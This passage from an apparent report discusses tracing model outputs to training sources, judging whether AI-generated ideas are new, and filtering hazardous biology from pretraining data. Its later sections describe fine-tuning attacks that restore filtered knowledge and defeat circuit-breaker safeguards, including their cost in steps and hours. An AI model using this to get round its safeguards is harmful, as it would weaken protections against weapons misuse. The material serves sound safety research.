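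Embeddings are good at finding texts on the same subject but much less reliable at distinguishing the small details that decide whether something works. A proposal for a copier plate of metallic selenium and one for amorphous selenium would probably get almost the same embedding, although only the amorphous plate holds a charge. An expert therefore has to read the results. The search can find a translated source only if the embedding software handles both languages well. It will also miss an idea that a patent showed only in a drawing.

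If a search by meaning finds nothing, the output may be new or nonsensical, or the software may have missed the source. Setting up the search for these two small model families took about 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor and about 20 terabytes of storage, though each search after that took little computation.

### Estimating which documents mattered

Neither kind of search can show that a document affected the model. Showing that would require retraining the model without the document, as in tests of counterfactual memorisation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, are meant to estimate the result without retraining.

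For any piece of text, software can calculate the small change to each weight that would make the text more probable. This list of changes is called a gradient. If a document's gradient points the same way as the output's, training on the document also made the output more probable. The formula is:

influence of document on output ≈ (output's gradient) × H⁻¹ × (document's gradient)

In a model with only two weights, leaving out H at first, an output gradient of (1, 2) and a document gradient of (2, 1) give an influence of 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. A document with the gradient (2, −1) has an influence of 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 0, so it made no difference to the output. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the model's errors on its training data grow as the weights move away from their final values. Where the errors grow sharply, the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place and one document can't shift them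 much, so the formula reduces that document's influence. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate, so researchers use approximations.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) got influence functions to work on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that documents in one language influenced outputs in another, which no search for exact words could detect. They also found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases were in the opposite order from the output's.

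In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used the method to compare recall with reasoning. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems to each of two Cohere models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each answer, they ranked five million documents from the pretraining corpus by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500.

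The researchers found the answer in those documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. The larger model's figure was lower, probably because its questions were more obscure (one asked when Yale's Beinecke Library opened). Some of the documents were in Spanish or Portuguese. For the maths problems, the figures were 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger, even though the researchers found many of the intermediate results elsewhere in the same five million documents.

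The top documents for the maths problems often contained a method for solving them. For all twenty problems that asked for the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with the others too. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general procedure and weren't looking up answers.

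If a model can work out a weapon design by general methods, there may be no source document to find or delete, and a trace would lead to textbooks. But the evidence so far comes from 2024 models doing school maths, such as calculating a slope, and engineering a device takes far more than that. The five million documents examined were only a small sample of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such basic arithmetic.

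In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason they give is that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present, they checked whether influence scores pointed to the supporting sentences. On average they did, but the results for individual facts were weak. With the best method, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. In the models trained on Wikipedia, the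 sentences ranked highest by one of the approximations mostly named only one half, and included fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Plain keyword search is sometimes just as good. Few studies cover a whole pretraining corpus, but *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scored every document in the English part of C4 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues report that its method was worse than BM25, a keyword search method, at finding documents that stated a given fact. The scores may still be right, because a document can affect a model without stating the fact. But someone who wants to find where a fact was written down should try a keyword search first.

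A high influence score is a reason to look at a document. Proving that the document influenced the output requires retraining the model without it and finding that the output changes. Such checks take a lot of processor time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 hours on them.

A low score doesn't show that a document had no influence, either. The formula estimates what would happen if one document were missing, and if twenty patents share a description, the other nineteen would make up for it. Each could get a low score even though the model learned the design from them as a group. The result also depends on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer who says that a hazardous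 paper had no influence on its model should report results from several methods.

### When the corpus is closed

Only the company that trained a closed model can run these methods on its corpus. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. An infini-gram index takes 7 bytes per token, so a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, the size of Qwen3 8B's, would need roughly 250 terabytes. That is a modest amount of storage for a large developer, and a regulator who wanted to know whether an output matched the training data could reasonably ask the company to search.

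Outsiders can search only the open web, patent databases and the public indexes of open corpora. A match shows only that the text was available to the developer, not that the model trained on it or that the output came from it. Google's Gemini app has offered a feature that highlights parts of an answer and shows similar Google results, but Liu and colleagues note that those results change in real time and aren't the same as Gemini's training data.

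Finding nothing is even weaker evidence. Search engines leave out some results, pages disappear, and a developer may have licensed books or journals that no search engine indexes. Patent databases are more complete, but inventors often describe the same thing in different words, so professional searchers use the patent offices' subject codes as well as keywords. Chemists can also search some databases by drawing a compound's structure, which helps when the compound has several names. When a source's main idea is in its drawings, someone may have to look through them.

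Arbitrary details are the most useful things to search for. Suppose a closed model explains dry copying and mentions charging a sulphur-coated plate by rubbing it with a handkerchief. The process doesn't require a handkerchief, so the detail points to Carlson's experiment, though not to his patent in particular, because histories of the copier also mention it. If an output contains several such details and only one public document has them all, that is strong evidence that the output draws on that document, even without access to the corpus.

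A document published after a model's knowledge cutoff normally can't be the source of its output, so publication dates can rule some documents out. But because cutoffs are approximate, a document published within a few months of the cutoff remains a possible source. A later document may also repeat much older material that could itself be the source.

Pasting a dangerous output into a public search engine gives it to another company. A tool that links outputs to their sources can also lead a user to the most dangerous documents in a corpus. Liu and colleagues raise this concern about private, copyrighted and toxic text, and it applies at least as much to weapons. An investigator can reduce these risks by searching for harmless but distinctive phrases from the output, and by using a private copy of the index if one is available.

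## Judging whether the idea in an output is new

After a search finds documents that resemble an output, someone still has to decide whether any of them contains the output's idea. Patent examiners routinely make such decisions, and their procedure also works on a model's output. According to Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2100*, which reproduces part of the US examiners' manual, they first determine what the applicant has invented, then search the prior art, and later check whether the invention is new and whether it was obvious.

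A patent applicant has to list the invention's elements in numbered claims. A model's output seldom comes with such a list, so an investigator has to write one, preferably before searching, because someone who has already read a similar patent can easily describe the output in that patent's terms and miss a difference. The list should also cover how the parts work together. For a dry copier, "powder sticks to the charged areas of the plate" can distinguish one machine from another, while "powder" alone is nearly useless.

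### Anticipation and obviousness

The investigator then looks for a single earlier source that has all the elements, arranged in the same way. Patent lawyers say such a source "anticipates" the invention, which means the invention isn't new. The manual, as BlueIron IP reproduces it, doesn't require the source to use the same words, so a paraphrase or translation can also anticipate an idea.

A source can even contain an element that its author never mentioned. USPTO's *Combined 102 and 103 Workshop* (2018) gives examiners a training example about indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug. The claim requires enough of the drug to block the body's production of prostaglandins. One earlier document describes using the drug against inflammation, and another shows that the drug works by blocking prostaglandin production. The first document alone anticipates the claim, because the dose it describes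 already has that effect. Similarly, a model that gives the first correct explanation of an old device hasn't invented a new one, although the explanation may be new and might help someone improve the device.

The earlier source must also enable a skilled person to make the thing, as Patent Court's *Anticipation under § 102* explains. A short story about a machine that copies documents with light wouldn't anticipate xerography. A broad category also doesn't usually anticipate each of its members. Chemistry patents often cover a huge family of compounds with one formula, and the fact that a compound fits the formula doesn't show that anyone had thought of that compound.

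If no single source contains every part of the invention, the examiner asks whether several sources together would have made it obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. That person must have had some reason to combine the sources and a reasonable expectation that the combination would work. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a combination of familiar parts is likely to be obvious when it yields only predictable results.

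Almost any invention looks obvious afterwards, so examiners also consider what happened at the time, such as whether others had tried and failed or whether experts doubted the idea.

If one source already describes the idea in an output, the output is a copy or a paraphrase, unless the model reached the idea independently. If several sources together make the idea obvious, it is a recombination. If neither is true and the idea works, it is an invention.

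### Xerography, element by element

The table compares the earlier example, the output that adds a lamp timer to Carlson's dry copier, with Carlson's patent, the imaginary timer manual and two findings that predate the patent. In the 1770s, the German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg found that powder settles in patterns on a charged slab of resin, and that he could lift the patterns off by pressing paper against them. In 1873, the English engineer Willoughby Smith reported that selenium conducts electricity better in the light.

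| Element of the output | Lichtenberg | Smith | Carlson | Timer manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insulating surface holds an electric charge | yes | no | yes | no |
| Light makes a material conduct better | no | yes | yes | no |
| Light from a page removes the charge except under the letters | no | no | yes | no |
| Powder sticks to the charged areas | yes | no | yes | no |
| Paper picks up the powder | yes | no | yes | no |
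| A timer switches off the lamp | no | no | no | yes |

If we judge the output today, the copier itself isn't new, because Carlson's patent has the first five elements and lacks only the timer. Carlson's warning about long exposures is a reason to add one, and nobody would be surprised if it worked, so the whole output is a recombination.

Without the timer, the copier was an invention when judged as of early 1937, before Carlson applied for a patent. Lichtenberg and Smith cover four of the five elements between them, but neither used light to shape a charge into the image of a page. More than twenty companies turned Carlson's idea down between 1939 and 1944, which suggests it wasn't obvious to people in the business, though a company can also refuse an idea for commercial reasons.

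An incomplete search can make an idea look more original than it is. In the 1930s, the Hungarian physicist Pál Selényi drew images in electric charge on an insulating surface and made them visible with powder. Carlson had read about this work. Adding Selényi to the table makes Carlson's remaining step look much smaller, although the third row stays unfilled because Selényi didn't use light to remove the charge.

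### When nobody has read both papers

Obviousness is hardest to judge when the parts of an idea come from fields whose researchers don't read each other's work. *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson, 1986) gives the classic example. Raynaud's syndrome makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. One group of medical papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help the patients, an idea he had not found in print. A small clinical trial later gave it some support.

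If some papers show that A affects B, and others show that B affects C, then A may affect C. Swanson called such a conclusion "undiscovered public knowledge". Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, describes the two sets of papers as logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive", which roughly means that they don't cite each other. Patrick Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, had already pointed out that a century-old discovery can remain part of public knowledge even if nobody alive has read the records of it.

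Swanson's idea recombined facts that were all already in print. It could also fairly be called an invention, because specialists in one field had little reason to read the other. Patent law partly reflects this. An examiner may combine only sources that come from the inventor's own field or bear on the same problem, so a link between two distant fields can count as non-obvious even if all its parts are old.

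The border is harder to draw for a language model because its training data may include both fields. Far more combinations become obvious if the imaginary skilled person in the obviousness test can use such a model, but without that assumption, outputs that a model produces easily will count as inventions. There is no neutral way to choose whether to allow the model, so an investigator should also report the facts behind the grade: how many sources the idea needs, whether they cite each other, and whether any of them suggests the combination. An idea that needs two papers from the same journal is much less remarkable than one that needs five from unrelated fields.

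Under US secrecy rules, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that itself needs protection. Likewise, a developer could remove every classified document from a training corpus and still leave a model with all the facts that make up a secret.

### The Erdős problems

Mathematics is a good field for testing the procedure because mathematicians can check a proof without building anything. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists on a website. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved.

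In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of these problems, and it directed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine others and partial solutions to eleven more. Sellke wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers retracted or amended their claims.

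All ten were clear cases of anticipation. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Finding ten overlooked papers was still useful. On dangerous subjects, finding such papers would be a concern, because a forgotten paper can help someone as much as a new idea can.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a less obvious mistake. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.2 to write a proof for Problem 333. Barreto announced it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. The output looked original because this time the model had produced an argument rather than a reference. The model may have worked out the answer independently, or learned it from the 1977 paper or something that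 discussed it.

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom had marked as open. Its Gemini model helped solve four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so old answers outnumbered new ones even among problems listed as open. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. In many cases, models pieced together existing theorems, often with a mathematician's help. This would usually count as recombination.

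The clearest example of invention is from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. The model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Those tools were public, so the proof also recombined known ideas, but the experts' surprise is strong evidence that the step wasn't obvious. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from a model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

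The mistakes of late 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now. They still show how people misjudge novelty, because the people involved knew the subject well and just hadn't found the earlier paper.

### Google's co-scientist and a hypothesis about bacteria

In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini models. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, was one of its first testers. He and his colleagues had spent years investigating how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. They had found that these pieces travel in shells that can attach to tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Before publishing this finding, the team asked the co-scientist how the DNA spreads so widely. Two days later, the system gave the same explanation as its top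 hypothesis.

The system's discovery was less independent than it first looked. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* (2025) that the researchers had given the system one of their own papers, from 2023, which already described how the pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. When the paper was published, the team thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The team later learned that the DNA could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés said that everything had been published, "but in different bits".

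In a table of the idea's elements, the 2023 paper would be the source for every row but one. The human experts took years to see the missing step, which suggests that it wasn't obvious. But they had a mistaken assumption to overcome, and the system may have got past it only by overlooking it. The question, which was how the same DNA could turn up in so many species, also hinted at the answer. Recombination seems the fairer grade, though a specialist could reasonably disagree. The case also shows little about what Gemini had memorised, because the crucial paper was among the material supplied to it.

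### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

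The company's biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

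The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and the repeats. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme in one virus, and the non-coding stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic then recognised the repeats, connected them with the partner gene and proposed that the three parts form a family. On this account, Anthropic's claim wasn't already in the 2021 article, though an expert looking closely at the same DNA might well have noticed the repeats.

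Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding" and that he had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, citing the New York Times, adds that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

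Private drafts generally don't count as prior art, so Anthropic's claim could be new under the patent test even if it depended on Mestre's work. Whether a claim is new and where it came from therefore need to be investigated separately. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his research. He thinks it more plausible that human scientists knew more and guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

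In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report session records that show Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly. This is evidence for an independent discovery, but training could still have influenced what Claude found interesting. All six researchers work for Anthropic, and the paper had not gone through peer review. An outside search of the training data for Mestre's drafts would help settle the matter, but only Anthropic can allow one. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas who was not involved, notes that separate groups often converge on the same result.

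### Borrowed research ideas

Experts can easily miss an earlier source if they aren't looking for one. In 2024, Si and colleagues had specialists rate research proposals on language technology, some by people and some by a language model, and the specialists judged the model's ideas more novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to presume that a model's proposal was plagiarised and to search for the source.

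The experts examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them using Si and colleagues' software, on twelve topics the experts knew well. Four were examples published by Si and colleagues, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated system from Sakana AI. The experts compared the documents only with papers available by April 2024, Claude's stated knowledge cutoff. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, which is close to anticipation. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the document mixed two or three earlier works, as in a recombination.

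Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers whose work the model seemed to have borrowed, who confirmed scores of 5 for seven of the 50 documents and 4 for five more, or 24% in total. Including cases in which nobody could be reached raises the figure to 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

One of Si and colleagues' own examples, which proposed a "resonance graph" for measuring how uncertain a model is, scored 5. An earlier paper had used the same thing under its ordinary name, a weighted adjacency matrix, but the reviewers in the original study hadn't noticed.

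People who look for plagiarism may also find too much of it. In four cases, the researchers behind the source paper lowered the expert's score by two points or more. Borrowing can also be partial. One of The AI Scientist's papers contained Byeongjun Park's methods without credit, but Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?* reports that it didn't copy his paper directly and proposed a new design for an image-generating model. Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written proposals in their sample, so their study doesn't show that models borrow more than people do. The study also covers only one field and models that are now old.

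Their second experiment shows why an automatic check is a weak safeguard. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as proposals that looked new and hid their sources. Given both the proposal and the original paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the match about 89% of the time. When the models had to find the paper themselves through an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded 68.5% of the time and Claude 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the sources in a smaller sample of 36. Recognising a source is fairly easy once someone has found it, so most of the effort in judging a worrying output should go into the search.

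### Rediscovery

The patent test shows whether an idea is old but not how the model arrived at it. Urbina and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. The program they used, which isn't a language model, proposes molecules to help chemists find drugs and normally avoids toxic compounds. To prepare for a conference on chemical weapons, they had it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

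Some of these were known chemical warfare agents, which the researchers recognised by comparing them with public databases. None of those agents had been in the program's training data, so it couldn't have memorised them. But the agents were decades old, so they weren't new either. The program had rediscovered them from general patterns in other molecules.

Rediscovery shows that a system can reach a dangerous design that its developers never gave it. It also gives some reason to take the system's unfamiliar proposals seriously, since the same method found compounds that are known to work. But this evidence is limited because the researchers made none of the new molecules, and a program can be right about some compounds and wrong about most of the others.

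Rediscovery is much harder to establish for a language model, because its training corpus may contain the answer in some form. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) sorts its cases into independent rediscoveries, literature searches and new results. In one of the rediscoveries, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 the first version of a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main result. GPT-5 did, though a second version with a stronger result was already online. Its weaker result and different proof suggest that it hadn't copied the second version. A cleaner test uses a model whose knowledge cutoff predates the idea.

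### Whether a new idea works

A proposal that resembles nothing in the literature may be original, or it may be absent because others saw that it was a bad idea. Patent examiners are little help in telling which, because they don't build the inventions they examine.

A model can propose many new designs that fail in laboratory tests. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Собрать и объяснить* (2026), a model trained on DNA proposed altered versions of a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers tested nearly 300 of them, and 16, or a little over 5%, were viable. So few worked even though the virus is one of the smallest and best understood in biology and there was a known working version to start from.

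Even the successes may be less novel than they look. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the experiment to giving a language model extra training on many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* and then asking for a poem with the same opening line. A slightly altered *Rime* would show only that the model knew the poem. The warning is fair, but producing a viral variant that differs from every known version and still works takes more than memorisation.

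A few successful tests can also hide many errors. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a paper in *Nature Communications* that used a language-model technique to predict what unstudied enzymes do. The team tested three of its predictions in the laboratory and confirmed them. Specialists later checked the published predictions and found hundreds of mistakes. Of about 450 supposedly new results, 135 were already in a public database, and others made no biological sense. The specialists knew the organism well enough to find these problems without laboratory work.

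### Judging a hazardous idea without building it

Nobody should build a weapon to find out whether its design is new, and publishing the design for comment would be nearly as bad. US patent examiners provide a precedent for judging inventions in private, since they can still decide whether an invention under a secrecy order qualifies for a patent.

Reviewers can use the list of elements to divide the work. One specialist can check whether a component is old and another whether a material would behave as the output assumes, without either seeing the complete idea. The group that eventually judges the combination should be as small as possible. Following Gupta and Pruthi, at least one member should assume an earlier source exists and try to find it. Another should look for reasons the idea would fail.

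Experts can learn a lot about whether an idea would work without testing it. They can check it against basic physics and chemistry, compare it with designs that are known to have failed, and estimate how much trial and error would remain. A knowledgeable reader could use these checks to reject the copier plate of metallic selenium in a minute. Courts consider similar questions when they decide whether a patent enables its invention, including how predictable the field is and how much guidance the text provides.

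Researchers can sometimes test the general principle with a harmless stand-in, but the more closely it resembles the real weapon, the more they learn about the weapon from the experiment. Detailed computer simulations have the same drawback because they can turn a vague suggestion into a usable design.

A group without security clearances can compare an idea only with public sources. A government laboratory may have studied and rejected the idea decades ago, so the group can conclude only that it is new to the public record. If the idea concerns nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule may apply, and the group should contact the Department of Energy before sending the idea to anyone else.

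The written verdict can leave out the idea and give the grade of origin, the number and kind of sources, the experts' estimate of the chance that the idea works, and their reasons in general terms. If the experts disagree, it is safer to treat the idea as though it works. Experts can be wrong, as they were about the unit distance conjecture, and more than twenty companies were wrong about the copier.

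## Withholding documents from training to see what the model can still work out

Comparing an output with prior art does not show whether the model needed to read about the idea. The most direct way to find out is to compare a model trained with certain texts to one trained without them, as is done to measure counterfactual memorisation. Here, researchers test what the second model can still do, as well as how well it predicts the missing wording. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference between the two models must come from the missing text.

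To test whether a model could explain dry copying without having read about it, a researcher would have to train a second model on a corpus that excludes both of Carlson's patents and every other account of the process. If that model can still explain the process, either the researcher missed some texts or the model worked it out from general physics. If it can't, a model of that size needs at least some of the excluded texts.

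Because retraining is so expensive, researchers have used fairly small models and removed whole subjects at once.

### Removing a subject from the corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch on the rest. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tested the models for proxy knowledge, which is legitimate expert knowledge that someone would need to understand weapon instructions, rather than for the instructions themselves. This let them publish their methods without publishing anything dangerous.

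Their filter has two stages. Software first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms, which a language model picked out of research papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus, which accounts for about 92% of the documents for the main part of training. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples that included ordinary biology papers that should be kept, then scores each remaining document from 0 to 1. The team preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they usually removed documents that scored above about 0.01.

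This arrangement takes little computation because the slower classifier reads less than a tenth of the documents. The corpus contains more than 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study. Filtering them added less than 1% to the computation that training required.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialised material. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once to reach the same total. All other settings were identical, which is why EleutherAI says the comparison supports causal claims.

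The "strong filter" removes every document that fails the word check, without using the classifier. This removes 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. The "weak filter" does the same in the main part but adds the classifier in the final part, where it removes only 4.96%.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, that presents each option to the model separately. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and takes the most probable one.

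| Filter | Proxy questions, options shown together | Proxy questions, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing scores 25%, so the useful measure is how much of the score above 25% disappears:

share removed = (score without filter − score with filter) ÷ (score without filter − 25%)

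For the weak filter, this gives 9.0 ÷ 18.0, or 50%, when the model sees the options together, and 84% when software scores the answers separately. The strong filter removes 42% on the first version and everything on the second. The versions may differ because the models still had some tricks for choosing among visible options, even after the team had dropped the easiest questions. Scoring the answers separately is probably the better measure of knowledge.

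The general tests give some idea of how much luck affects these comparisons. On one that asks for the last word of a passage, the model with the weak filter scored 54% and the unfiltered model 47%. Removing biology papers seems unlikely to improve this skill by seven points, so part of the difference may be variation between training runs. The drop in proxy knowledge is more convincing because it appeared in all four combinations of filters tested. It was at least 6 points on the first version of the test and nearly 10 on the second. The conference version of the study, *Deep Ignorance* (2026), reports the same main results.

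### Telling missing knowledge from hidden knowledge

A low score can mean that a model lacks some knowledge, or that a safeguard stops it from using knowledge it has. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little more on a smaller set of text, helps to tell these apart.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered one that had circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. They first fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' proxy scores didn't change. The Wikipedia text couldn't have taught the subject, so the model with circuit breaking must already have had the knowledge.

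The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the withheld subject, using 24,453 papers from the same collection as the test questions. Training went through the papers twice, for a total of about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Three hundred million tokens is still a small amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They think finding good training text would be harder, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble. An attacker who already had such a collection would have less need of the model, though the papers would be of little use to someone who couldn't understand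 them.

Filtering did almost nothing to stop models from using information in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of withheld papers, and then tested the models with and without the relevant summary. Without it, the filtered models were close to guessing. With it, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. They had lost the facts but could still read about them, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed. (Whether this would help a person more than simply reading the page is something only trials with people can show.)

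Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model on the subject and gave it the summary.

The weakness could be useful for a commercial model that people can use only through the developer's own service. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could keep sensitive biology out of the model's weights and let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database that contains it.

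### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, but filtered out harmful information about all CBRN weapons. They too trained pairs of models from scratch. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool of documents to keep it the same size as the unfiltered one.

For models they describe as medium-sized, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of error of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction, using the same formula as above:

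(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The actual drop was therefore under three percentage points. That was too large to be measurement error, but even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little knowledge for a filter to remove. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, prose and code did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

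A filter that looks accurate on test documents may still work badly on a real corpus. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what counts as harmful, was slightly more accurate on their test documents than a much smaller classifier trained for the purpose. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small classifier. A model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the test documents, which language models had written, were too different from real web pages. They used the small classifier alone for their main result.

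They left testing how well the filtered models would resist fine-tuning to future work. Other developers have also mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked.

### Removing single tokens

A long document may contain only a few sensitive sentences. A filter that removes whole documents must either discard the harmless text or keep the sensitive part, and a model can learn from even short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally quoted a little French, and the model picked up basic French.

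Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to do anything dangerous.

Software has to use context to decide which tokens are medical, since "virus" could be about medicine or computer security. Rathi and Radford used the internal activity of an existing model, Gemma 2, to label tokens that strongly activated features associated with medicine. They then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels so they could process the whole corpus with less computation.

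The experiment withheld medical tokens in two ways. The milder method let the model read a medical token as context but never trained it to predict that token. The stricter method replaced the token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. For the same loss of medical knowledge, both methods did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering out whole documents did.

For the largest model, the stricter version made predictions of medical text as poor as if the model had trained with over 7,000 times less computation. The equivalent figure for document filtering was about 30. These numbers are easier to picture as model sizes. Under a common rule for dividing computation between a model's size and its training data, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters:

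1.8 billion ÷ √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters
1.8 billion ÷ √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

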